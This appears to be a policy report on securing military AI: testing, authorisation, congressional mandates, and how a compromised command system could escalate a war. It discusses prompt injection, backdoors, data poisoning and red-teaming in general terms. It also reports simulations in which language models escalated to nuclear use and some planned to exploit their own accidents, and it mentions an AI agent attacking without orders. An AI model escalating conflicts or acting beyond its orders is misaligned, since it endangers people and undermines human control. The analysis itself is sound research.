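In the short run, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders on weapons and other systems that are slow to update. An attacker needs only one working flaw and can tolerate failed attempts, while a defender has to check each finding, write a repair that doesn't break anything, test it and install it everywhere. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than those later steps. On office networks that update automatically, defenders may gain the advantage much sooner.

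Defenders have better prospects in the long run. They can search their code before they release it and read all of it, whereas an enemy usually has to work from whatever parts of a weapon's software it can obtain. A repaired flaw also stays repaired if later changes don't bring it back. If programmers add n new flaws to a system each year, and defenders remove a share r of all the flaws present, the number will settle at about

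S = n / r

A system that gains 30 new flaws a year and has 10 per cent of its existing flaws removed annually ends up with about 300. If AI raises the share removed to 50 per cent, the total falls to 60. But if AI also leads programmers to write far more code, and the number of new flaws doubles to 60 a year, the total settles at 120. The gain depends on finding flaws before release and on installing repairs. If a weapon can't take the repairs, the share removed stays low however good the scanner is.

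This reasoning applies less well to the defensive agents themselves. No patch permanently prevents prompt injection, and replacing one model with another can bring back weaknesses that developers had fixed in the old one. A military could start by using AI to search and verify code in a laboratory, where a hijacked tool can do only limited harm. On the live network, it could let agents act alone only where it can tolerate the expected number of mistakes.

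## Do military testing and purchasing rules catch these weaknesses?

Military testing and purchasing rules catch some of these weaknesses. Testers can find an unpatched server or an account with too much access, though programmes don't always fix the problems they find. These checks work less well on language models, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and its supplier may replace it within weeks. Congress ordered new security rules for military AI in December 2025, but no public evidence yet shows whether they work.

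### Authorisation and testing

Software needs an authority to operate (ATO) before it can run on an American military network. An official reviews the system's security and formally accepts the remaining risk. The process is mostly manual and often takes months, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*.

This review mainly covers the software, its settings and where it runs. Impact Levels have a similar focus. The Level 5 clearance of ChatGPT and Grok lets staff give them sensitive unclassified files, but it doesn't show how often the model would follow a hidden instruction in one of those files.

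In developmental testing, the programme and its contractor check a system against written requirements while engineers are still building it. It is straightforward to check that a radio reaches 50 kilometres, but much harder to check that an AI assistant summarises intelligence accurately, because two good analysts would write different summaries and no model avoids errors completely. Someone has to decide in advance how many errors are acceptable, and of what kind.

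In operational testing, ordinary troops use the finished system in realistic conditions, often while a red team attacks it. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, oversees these tests for major programmes. The results describe the version tested. Results for a missile may stay accurate for years, but a supplier's next update to a language model could make its results obsolete.

DOT&E wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from a system's first months in service. GAO has also urged the Pentagon to test in repeated rounds and involve testers earlier. Both ideas suit AI because testing would continue as the model changed. But operational testers are useful partly because they don't rely on the contractor's account, and they would now use more of the contractor's data.

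### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a model obeys a hidden instruction 5 per cent of the time. It will pass a single test 95 times out of 100, and it has a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 tests in a row. If the model passes every test and the tests are independent, the number needed for 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below p is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests. One of the teams in GAO's 2018 audit had only 41 hours with its system, enough for 2,460 tests at one a minute.

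Software could run 3,000 attempted attacks in an afternoon. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have asked industry for an "evaluation harness" to standardise tests of suppliers' AI, according to a news digest, Pub K Group's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. But the results would apply only to the kinds of attack tested. NIST, the American standards institute, notes that security evaluations must keep changing because real attackers adapt to each target, and it recommends competitions in which people attack the models.

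The tests also have to be repeated for each new model. In a January 2026 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. If each approval took six months, suppliers would always have replaced their models by the time officials approved them. The Pentagon was far from meeting the 30-day target with ChatGPT. Officials said in December 2025 that it would soon join GenAI.mil, but it arrived at the end of August 2026, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Contract negotiations may account for some of the delay.

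The Pentagon has responded by automating approval. Its new authorisation scheme relies on continuous monitoring, tests based on real threats and the reuse of earlier assessments, according to the Department of War. The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which opened in October 2026, lets suppliers submit code and learn almost immediately whether it meets the Army's standards. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants the process to take minutes. Another official, David Wright, said the aim was "not to lessen the security requirements", Mitchell reports.

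Gatekeeper should help with ordinary flaws, such as outdated components in the software around a model. It is less likely to catch a backdoor in the model itself, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no code scanner can interpret.

Advice from allied governments implies slower updates. In April 2024 the NSA and other security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run AI built by someone else. They recommend fully evaluating the accuracy, performance and security of each new version of a model before using it. This can be done within a 30-day deadline only if the evaluation is largely automatic. The advice is voluntary, and nobody publishes a record of who follows it. It also predates the military's AI agents. More recently, David C at Britain's National Cyber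 Security Centre advised limiting what a misled agent can do, which doesn't require predicting how the next version will behave.

### DARPA's attacks on battlefield AI

When DARPA launched its SABER programme in March 2025, the Pentagon had no well-developed way to test the AI in its fielded systems against a realistic attacker. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, explains in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that this was because researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could examine the model, so nobody knew how well those attacks would work in a war.

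SABER is supposed to answer that over 24 months. Its red team of specialists in hacking, electronic warfare and physical deception attacks the AI in ground vehicles and drones during exercises of at least a week. The organisers vary how much the attackers know about the system, from full access to none, which should show how much of the danger depends on inside knowledge an enemy might not have. They also plan to test poisoned training data.

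The programme will reveal much less about command networks. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) rules out language models and cyberattacks on command nodes. SABER focuses on models that classify what a sensor detects. It looks for weaknesses but does not develop defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the defenders.

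The public may never see SABER's results, because it is a Secret-level programme and participants need DARPA's approval to publish anything. One participant, BAE Systems, received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

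### What Congress has ordered

The main American rules on the security of military AI are in the annual defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025. One provision, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), applies to the Pentagon itself. It gave the defence secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to introduce a department-wide policy that must cover prompt injection, tampering, data leaks and attacks through suppliers, and set standards for testing and monitoring.

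The secretary also had to review how well current practices work and report to the armed services committees by 31 August. The review had to cover AI that staff use without authorisation, as alleged in the Accenture case. Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public, and Congress did not require publication.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers companies that develop, store or host AI for the military. The defense secretary must write a security framework that addresses data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats, then make it binding through contract rules. The most capable models should get protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. But Congress set a deadline only for a progress update, not for the framework itself, and told the secretary to weigh the framework's benefits against how much it would slow AI down.

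Congress also wanted the framework to build on existing schemes, including one that certifies contractors' cybersecurity. In July the Pentagon suspended the next phase of that scheme while it reviews the burden on companies, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Contractors therefore don't know how demanding that part of the framework will be.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises several other relevant provisions. Section 1533 orders a Pentagon team to write a framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing and security. Section 1507 bars the secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams without certifying the decision to Congress. Congress wants approvals to be faster as well as safer, so Section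 1521 sets deadlines for officials who authorise cloud services. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, suspects that the Pentagon will apply the framework with less emphasis on safety than Congress wrote into it.

Further rules are still proposals. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill introduced by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. The companies would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days. They would also have to confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The Pentagon would learn of problems that suppliers can now keep to themselves, but the reports would go to officials rather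 than the public. The bill might not cover a consultancy whose employee connects a private agent to a military network.

A House subcommittee's draft for the next defence act includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models quickly, according to the House Armed Services Committee.

### Whose job is it to secure the model?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, thinks AI companies bear much of the responsibility. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that he told a conference in June 2026 that companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of their models. He was referring more to models that can serve as cyber weapons, such as Anthropic's Mythos, than to attacks on the military's own assistants. His remark was an opinion, so it places no duty on companies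 and produces no test results that anyone could publish.

Only the supplier can do some of the security work, such as filtering training data and training a model to resist prompt injection. But the supplier usually can't see which secret documents its model reads or what an agent's account can change. The Pentagon knows those things, but it usually can't inspect a commercial model's parameters or training text. Thorough testing would need both kinds of access, so a contract that assigns security to one side leaves part of the system unexamined.

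The Pentagon's other demands may complicate this. Hegseth's memo calls for contracts that allow "any lawful use", and a presidential memorandum from June orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Mondaq. A company could drop a restriction on surveillance and still keep its defences against hackers. But some safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests from anyone, and it could be harder to lift those for the government while keeping them in place against hackers.

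### Fewer testers

The Pentagon cut back the office that oversees operational tests while it was adopting AI. Hegseth ordered the cuts in May 2025. A review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists civilian posts at the office that add up to 89 before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. News reports give a higher starting figure of 126. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, sometimes in fields they did not know well. They also feared that the armed services would use a fast-track route for new weapons to avoid some tests.

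That fear has some basis. The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts in February 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

The drop from 265 programmes is weaker evidence of lost scrutiny than it seems, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The team that assesses cybersecurity also recovered better than most, falling from ten posts to five and then rising to nine, according to GAO. GAO found a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this happening. Such a case would be hard to find, because testers would not have recorded the fault.

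Restoring the old posts would not be enough to test AI. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E reports that cyber test teams need more expertise in cloud systems and in AI-based attack and defence. It also wants specialists who can collect and analyse enough data to measure an AI system's risk. It plans to study how the cuts have affected testing expertise across the department.

### The case for moving faster

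Hegseth's January memo lists authorisations and testing among the "blockers" to AI and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. He argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a November 2025 speech on the whole weapons-buying system, reported by Defense News, he described accepting more risk in purchasing to reduce risk in combat.

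Slow approval can itself increase risk, because newer models often resist prompt injection better. If a headquarters faced 100 comparable attacks during a six-month wait for approval, five or six would succeed against Claude Opus 4.8 and about two against its successor, Opus 5, at the benchmark rates for each model. Delay may also tempt staff to use private tools that nobody has checked.

The systems that AI would replace or connect may also be insecure. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covers 24 of the Pentagon's business computing programmes, which planned to spend $10.9 billion over three years. Two had no approved cybersecurity strategy, and four had no plan for zero trust. Seven reported delays, with a median of 15 months. If the military keeps an old system until its replacement has passed every test, it can therefore be left with known weaknesses for years.

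These are good arguments for replacing a model quickly when its permissions stay the same and automatic tests show that it resists attacks at least as well as the old one, but much weaker arguments for giving an agent new powers. An agent that gets worse after an update may change the settings of a live network, whereas a chat assistant may write a bad summary. Hegseth's memo doesn't draw this distinction. It orders officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions, but the public part doesn't require them to measure security.

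### Britain and NATO

In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence also began replacing one-off accreditation with Secure by Design, which makes a programme's leaders responsible for security throughout the system's life. This suits software that changes often, but it relies on leaders who also want to deliver on time. The ministry has published its rules for AI, JSP 936, but it doesn't appear to publish test results for individual systems as DOT&E does.

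NATO has released less information. Its version of Maven can run any AI model, but NATO doesn't appear to have said whether the accreditation for the classified network covers only the platform or also each model that commands may add. It also doesn't appear to have published what the accreditors tested.

### What outsiders cannot know

Much of this secrecy is justified, since a list of unfixed weaknesses would help an enemy. But it means that when an AI system is missing from the public results, outsiders can't tell whether it passed, failed a classified test or was never tested. They also can't see whether programmes fixed the problems testers found, or how much risk an official accepted when authorising a system.

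Secrecy can hamper the testers too. GAO found that the testing office had lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder for staff to oversee classified programmes. If fewer people in government can examine a secret system, we have less reason to assume that someone has checked it.

The Pentagon could publish more without naming any flaws. DOT&E already reports each year how many of the systems it assessed could survive an attack. It could publish a similar count for AI systems, along with the number of models that changed after their last test.

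## Could a compromised AI command system make war more likely or wider?

A compromised AI command system could make war more likely or wider, mostly by misleading the people who rely on it or making them afraid to rely on it. No cyberattack is publicly known to have started a war between states, and governments have rarely answered hacking with military force. But states have little experience of hacking during a direct war between nuclear powers, when a false report or a hidden intruder would matter most.

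Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Most research on how cyberattacks could cause it concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) describes three ways a country might come to use nuclear weapons. Its leaders may choose to use them to win or avoid defeat. A war that they meant to keep conventional may draw them into using nuclear weapons. Or a weapon may go off by accident, for example because a crew misunderstands an order.

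### False reports

Suppose two countries are in a standoff, and one of them uses an AI platform to combine satellite images, intercepted messages and troop reports. An intruder changes the recorded positions of the other country's missile launchers so they appear to have left their bases. The model summarises the altered data correctly and warns of a coming attack. A commander who has minutes to decide, and has not seen the original images, orders an air strike on the launchers. The other government knows that its launchers never moved, so the strike looks unprovoked, and it retaliates.

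Bombing a radar station alerts its owner, but Acton (2020) points out in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a cyberattack can feed decision-makers false information without any sign of an attack. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed to destroy centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, also showed the plant's operators reassuring readings so that they would not discover the cause of the damage. An AI system can also mislead its users without an intruder. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 overview, warns that AI decision aids may hallucinate in a crisis.

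Leaders are more likely to believe a false warning if they already expect an attack. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, an alarm is real about 9 per cent of the time. In a crisis, when the chance is 5 per cent, the same alarm is real about 98 per cent of the time. These figures assume that false alarms happen at random, but an intruder who can cause one will time it for a crisis.

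The best protection is a second source that the intruder has not reached. In November 1979 computers at the American warning centre in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In the crisis example, if a second sensor that misses only 1 per cent of real attacks showed nothing, the chance that the alarm is real would fall from 98 to about 34 per cent.

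AI could make this kind of check easier or harder. Schneider argues that modern warning networks have so many overlapping sensors that hacking one achieves little, since software can discard a reading that disagrees with the rest. AI can also help maintain an overall picture when some sensors fail. But the analysis happens in a few large processing centres, and an intruder who altered the data there could corrupt what looked like many separate sources. Schneider considers manipulated data the most likely and most dangerous form of cyberattack on nuclear systems. This judgement is based on how the networks are built, because there are no known cases.

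### Losing trust in one's own systems

Leaders may also act rashly because they no longer trust their systems. Suppose a military discovers that an intruder has been inside its command network for months. It doesn't know what the intruder changed or whether orders would still get through. If it waits, it may lose control of its forces. Its leaders might put their weapons on alert or attack while they still can.

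Governments might also authorise officers further down the chain to fire if they lose contact with headquarters, known as predelegation. This makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by cutting communications. But Acton warns that an officer could mistake a local communications failure for an attack, or use the weapons without permission. A government might even remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, for fear that hackers could use them to lock it out of its own weapons.

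A suspected intrusion can make war more likely even if no one has hacked the system. If a government believes that its enemy can hack it without leaving a trace, finding no trace does little to reassure it. Its suspicion of hidden malware can last indefinitely, whereas a false warning of incoming missiles ends when no missiles arrive. Acton adds that operators may be tempted to blame hackers for a breakdown if they would otherwise be held responsible.

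AI models could make such suspicions harder to settle, since odd mistakes are normal for them and current tests can't rule out a backdoor. A military could switch off a model it suspected, but doing so during a war might leave its staff without the main system they had trained on.

Small nuclear powers may have the most reason to worry. Schneider thinks it would take little to make a state such as North Korea fear losing control of its nuclear forces and use them first. A 2022 North Korean law allows first use if the leadership judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

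### Why dependence on networks can reward a first strike

The more a military depends on its network, the more an enemy gains by attacking that network at the start of a war. Schneider's *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* (2019) argues that the information revolution can create dangerous instability in this way, and that greater centralisation and dependence on data could make it worse. CNAS's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016) gives an earlier, more detailed version of the argument. In its example, a digital upgrade raises an old Soviet-designed air defence missile's advertised chance of destroying its target from 50 per cent to between 72 and 99 per cent, but leaves the radar newly open to attack through its network.

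Both sides then have a reason to strike first. The weaker side may think it can win only by crippling its opponent's network at the outset. The stronger side knows this, and may destroy the weapons that threaten its network before the weaker side can use them.

The rule for when a defensive agent should respond to an alarm also shows how these two fears can increase each other. If D is the extra harm from letting the other side strike first and W is the harm from starting a needless war, striking first does less expected harm than waiting only when the chance of an attack is above W / (D + W). With W nine times D, that threshold is 90 per cent. If a government becomes so dependent on its network that D triples, the threshold falls to 75 per cent. The other side can see that its rival now has more reason to strike early, so it too becomes more afraid of being attacked.

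The argument is more convincing for conventional war than for nuclear war. A needless nuclear war would be so terrible that W would be far larger than any plausible D, and the threshold would stay close to 100 per cent. The argument also assumes that a first strike would work and that the victim has no good alternative to its network. CNAS considers militaries most stable when they use digital networks but can still fight without them. A headquarters that practises working without its AI tools therefore gives an enemy less reason to attack those tools.

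### Spying that looks like an attack

Before attacking a network, hackers usually have to get into it, look around and leave a way back in. Spies do much the same, so a country that finds an intruder may not be able to tell whether it is spying or preparing an attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examined Chinese and American leaders' views, their organisations and how they operate in cyberspace, and concludes that the risk of this ambiguity leading to unintended escalation in a future crisis "cannot be dismissed".

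Suppose American hackers enter a Chinese command network solely to learn whether China is about to fire its missiles. Chinese defenders find the code during a crisis and can't tell in time whether it is meant to monitor the missiles or disable them. Acton notes that even if they were sure the code was for spying, that would not be very reassuring, because the same access could be used for an attack. Stolen information about where missiles are hidden could also help the United States destroy them. China might then disperse its missiles to protect them, and the United States might take this as preparation for launch.

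This danger is greatest where nuclear and conventional forces share networks, an arrangement researchers call entanglement. *Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) brought the problem to wider attention. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which watch for nuclear missiles and also help defend against conventional ones. China or Russia might attack the satellites only to get its conventional missiles through, but Washington could see the attack as the first step of a nuclear strike.

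American leaders might also respond forcefully even if they didn't expect an immediate nuclear attack. Part of US nuclear strategy is to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles before launch and intercepting the rest. This requires working satellites and communications. If those were failing, leaders might feel they had to act before they lost the option. US nuclear policy in 2018 explicitly raised the possibility of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems.

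Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, such as the Global Command and Control System, have become more common partly because they are cheaper. Acton (2019) reports in *For Better or For Worse* that cost-cutting since the Cold War has also reduced the number of backups in the American system. AI adds to the incentive to combine nuclear and conventional data.

In *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa argue that these fears are overstated. They reject the idea that a country would use its nuclear weapons just because it might lose them, and point out that militaries have often used dual-purpose systems without causing a nuclear war. The war in Ukraine offers some support for their view. Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But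 Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to see either strike as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. The same strikes by the United States would have been much more alarming.

### Responses that go too far

An automated system can escalate a conflict before anyone has decided to. CNAS warned in 2016 that network defences which automatically hack back could become "virtual tripwires". Suppose a defensive agent detects an intrusion and disables the server it came from. If the intruder was working through a hijacked hospital computer in a neutral country, the agent has attacked a hospital. If the server belonged to a rival's military, the rival sees an attack and its own defences may respond. Defensive agents can produce many false alarms, so the same escalation could also begin without an intrusion. The Army's Project Griffin is less dangerous in this respect because its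 planned actions affect the Army's own network.

Human approval helps only if the person has time to check the machine's output. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the operators had very little time to decide whether to fire. Nobody had hacked the system, but operators under the same time pressure could also fail to catch a classification that an attacker had corrupted.

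Attacks can also spread further than the attacker intended. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage. Acton explains that such effects are hard to predict because an attacker rarely has a complete map of the target's connections and can't test the malware on the real network without revealing it. Malware aimed at an ordinary supply system could therefore reach nuclear forces, even if the attacker tried to avoid them.

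### Attacks without a clear author

In February 1998 the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq when it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, then a White House official, later said that the government assumed Iraq was responsible. According to Acton, the hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

Investigators usually identify an attacker more accurately when they have more time, but in a crisis they may have little. A government that finds malware in its nuclear command system during a confrontation with Russia will naturally suspect Russia, even though China and North Korea also have reasons to break into that system. It may then retaliate against the wrong country. A third country could cause this unintentionally, because it might have planted the malware years earlier to spy.

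AI agents can carry out an attack that no person ordered, as in the Hugging Face incident. In that case, two friendly companies could establish what had happened by comparing their records. A government accused of hacking a rival's command network would find it much harder to prove that one of its AI agents had acted without orders, because the proof would be in secret logs and a guilty government would offer the same excuse.

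### What people did in wargames

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest experiment on these questions. Its 580 players were split into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a country whose nuclear-armed neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The two countries were equal in strength. Many players were senior professionals, but only about one in six described themselves as nuclear experts.

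The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some teams learned that they could hack the neighbour's NC3 and probably block its nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Some learned that the neighbour could do the same to them. Others learned both or neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the first scenario | Nuclear use in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A hack, but no weakness | 41% | 21% |
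| A hack and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness, but no hack | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The teams that could hack their opponent were therefore more dangerous than those that feared being hacked. Hardly anyone saw the weakness as a reason to use nuclear weapons early. In the teams that had only the weakness, 60 per cent of players said it made them more restrained about nuclear use in the first scenario, and 48 per cent in the second. One player mentioned "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real".

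By contrast, players were very confident in the hack, even though the researchers had described the hack and the weakness in equally uncertain terms. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams with only the hack used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had the weakness. More than 30 per cent of the teams without a hack wrote one into their plans anyway. Of 43 teams that described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 relied on hacking, and 19 of these combined it with other attacks such as air strikes. Players often saw the hack as a covert and less provocative option.

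Many teams responded to the weakness by delegating launch authority in advance or automating launch, although the study does not report how many. One team would have let lower-level commanders launch a nuclear retaliation for a successful hack of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), even without a nuclear attack. If an officer mistook a breakdown for a hack, that rule could lead to nuclear war.

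These results are good evidence that a vulnerable country will not necessarily fire first. They are weaker evidence of how often nuclear war would follow. If the teams were evenly divided, 21 per cent is only about six teams. The teams also had no live opponent, so nobody had to respond to a real counter-attack. The researchers deliberately made the hack much more effective than a real one would probably be. Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses how hard it is to gain covert control of NC3, but warns that attempts could still cause confusion and miscalculation.

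The game did not include AI, but its results suggest that AI's skill at finding software flaws could lead a government to believe it can disarm an enemy with a hack. That government might then take risks it would otherwise have avoided, and discover too late that the hack had only partly worked.

### What language models did in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models act when put in charge of imaginary countries. The models in these experiments were not compromised, so the results are only indirect evidence here.

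In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight AI-run countries interact over two simulated weeks. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models, though developers have since replaced these too. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

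The models used nuclear weapons far more readily than the human teams. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or went further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing. But the rates for people and models aren't directly comparable, because the people wrote one plan per scenario while the models had up to 40 turns to escalate. The models also played to win, and one of the two leaders they portrayed had a high tolerance for risk.

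GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one test may be dangerous under another time limit. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain some of the change. If a military used such a model for advice, a false report that time was running out could affect its advice as much as a false report about the enemy.

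Payne's simulated accidents come closest to a compromised system. The game occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told this was an accident, so the attack looked deliberate to its opponent. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen very severe actions in both of those cases. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents, which might make them look reckless to the opponent.

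No military is publicly known to let a language model make such decisions. A more realistic danger is that a model influences a tired official who has ten minutes to choose, and neither kind of experiment tests this. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more wargames on how AI affects people's decisions in nuclear crises. It would be useful if the organisers secretly corrupted the AI's advice in some of them.

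### Why hacking has seldom led to war

Studies of past cyber operations are much more reassuring than the scenarios. Schneider's review of large collections of cases, wars that included cyberattacks, wargames and surveys finds that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* likewise reports that digital conflict typically does not lead to escalation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed in 2019 that cyber operations had not been escalatory until then, but warned that new American policies allowing pre-emptive cyberattacks could change this.

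Several plausible reasons explain the restraint. Most hacks do no lasting physical damage and kill nobody, so the public rarely demands revenge. The victim can often keep the attack secret, which makes it easier not to respond. Hacking can also replace violence. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, and American officials told reporters that the military had carried out a cyberattack instead.

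One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the bombing added little to the fighting. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that it is useful to ask how cyber operations escalate under particular political conditions. An operation that lets two cautious rivals avoid fighting in peacetime might start a fight when both expect war.

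The record is therefore weak evidence about the most dangerous cases. Governments may have stayed calm because their enemies avoided the targets that would have provoked them, such as nuclear command systems. That restraint might not last in a crisis. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* predicts that each side would consider a limited or reversible attack on the other's command systems early on, because the public wouldn't see it and it would bring a military advantage if the crisis escalated.

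AI could also make some crises safer. Better analysis of sensor data could expose a false alarm sooner or show that a rival's missiles are still in their bases. Doubt about an AI system may calm commanders, as doubt about NC3 calmed many wargame players. A commander who knows the system can be wrong may wait for a second source. But this works only if the commander can wait, and the military has been buying AI largely to act faster.

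### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for people to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had made this commitment together. The United States, Britain and France had made similar statements in 2022.

The commitment rules out letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, the worst option that some wargame teams chose. But it is a political statement that does not define "control" and includes no way to verify compliance. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, was not part of it. It also does not cover conventional weapons, although a conventional strike based on false data could start a war that later turns nuclear.

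The statement also allows AI to shape what the human sees. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions itself. A president who orders a launch because a corrupted system has reported incoming missiles is still formally in control. Predelegating launch authority to an officer is also compatible with the statement, since the officer is a person.

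A stronger commitment could require people to check any warning of attack against data that no AI system has processed, as the officers did in 1979. That would take time, and a president may have only minutes before missiles land. Giving up plans to launch before an attack arrives would allow more time. Acton thinks this would reduce the risk from attacks on warning systems, but countries would then have to trust that enough of their weapons would survive. He reported in 2019 that China appeared to be considering a move toward such plans.

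### Keeping hackers away from nuclear command

Acton proposes that nuclear powers agree not to launch any cyber operations, including spying, against each other's nuclear forces and command systems. Inspectors couldn't verify such an agreement in the usual way, but each country would be scanning its own networks, so a country that cheated would risk discovery and a response in kind.

In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi set a modest precedent for limits on hacking when they agreed not to hack companies to steal their secrets for commercial gain. Three years later, an American counterintelligence agency reported that Chinese hacking was below its pre-agreement level and aimed mostly at defence contractors and technology firms. This suggests that such promises can change behaviour, though giving up a way to disable an enemy's missiles is a much larger sacrifice. Most wargame teams that had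 such a hack used it once the crisis became serious.

An agreement not to hack nuclear systems would be hard to write because nuclear and conventional forces share networks. If it covered every system with a nuclear role, it would also protect satellites and communications used in conventional war, which militaries would be reluctant to spare. If it left those out, hackers could still set off a nuclear alarm while attacking a permitted target. Investigators could also blame a country for someone else's malware, making it appear to have broken the agreement.

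Separating the networks would remove much of this difficulty, but governments have reasons not to do it. Acton and colleagues write that Russia would struggle with the cost. China may see an advantage in mixing the two, because an enemy that fears hitting nuclear forces by mistake may hesitate to attack conventional ones. Schneider notes that an attacker who can tell exactly which network is nuclear can also be more confident of disabling it.

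Each country can take some precautions without an agreement. Acton recommends that only the head of state or government should be able to approve a cyber operation against another country's nuclear systems, after seeing at least one option that avoids them. That would prevent an eager commander from taking the risk alone, but leaders may still underestimate that risk. Militaries can also store less information that hackers could steal. Only the crew of an American missile submarine on patrol knows where it is, so nobody can find it by hacking headquarters. A military that pools its units' locations for an AI planner would have to leave such forces out to keep this protection.

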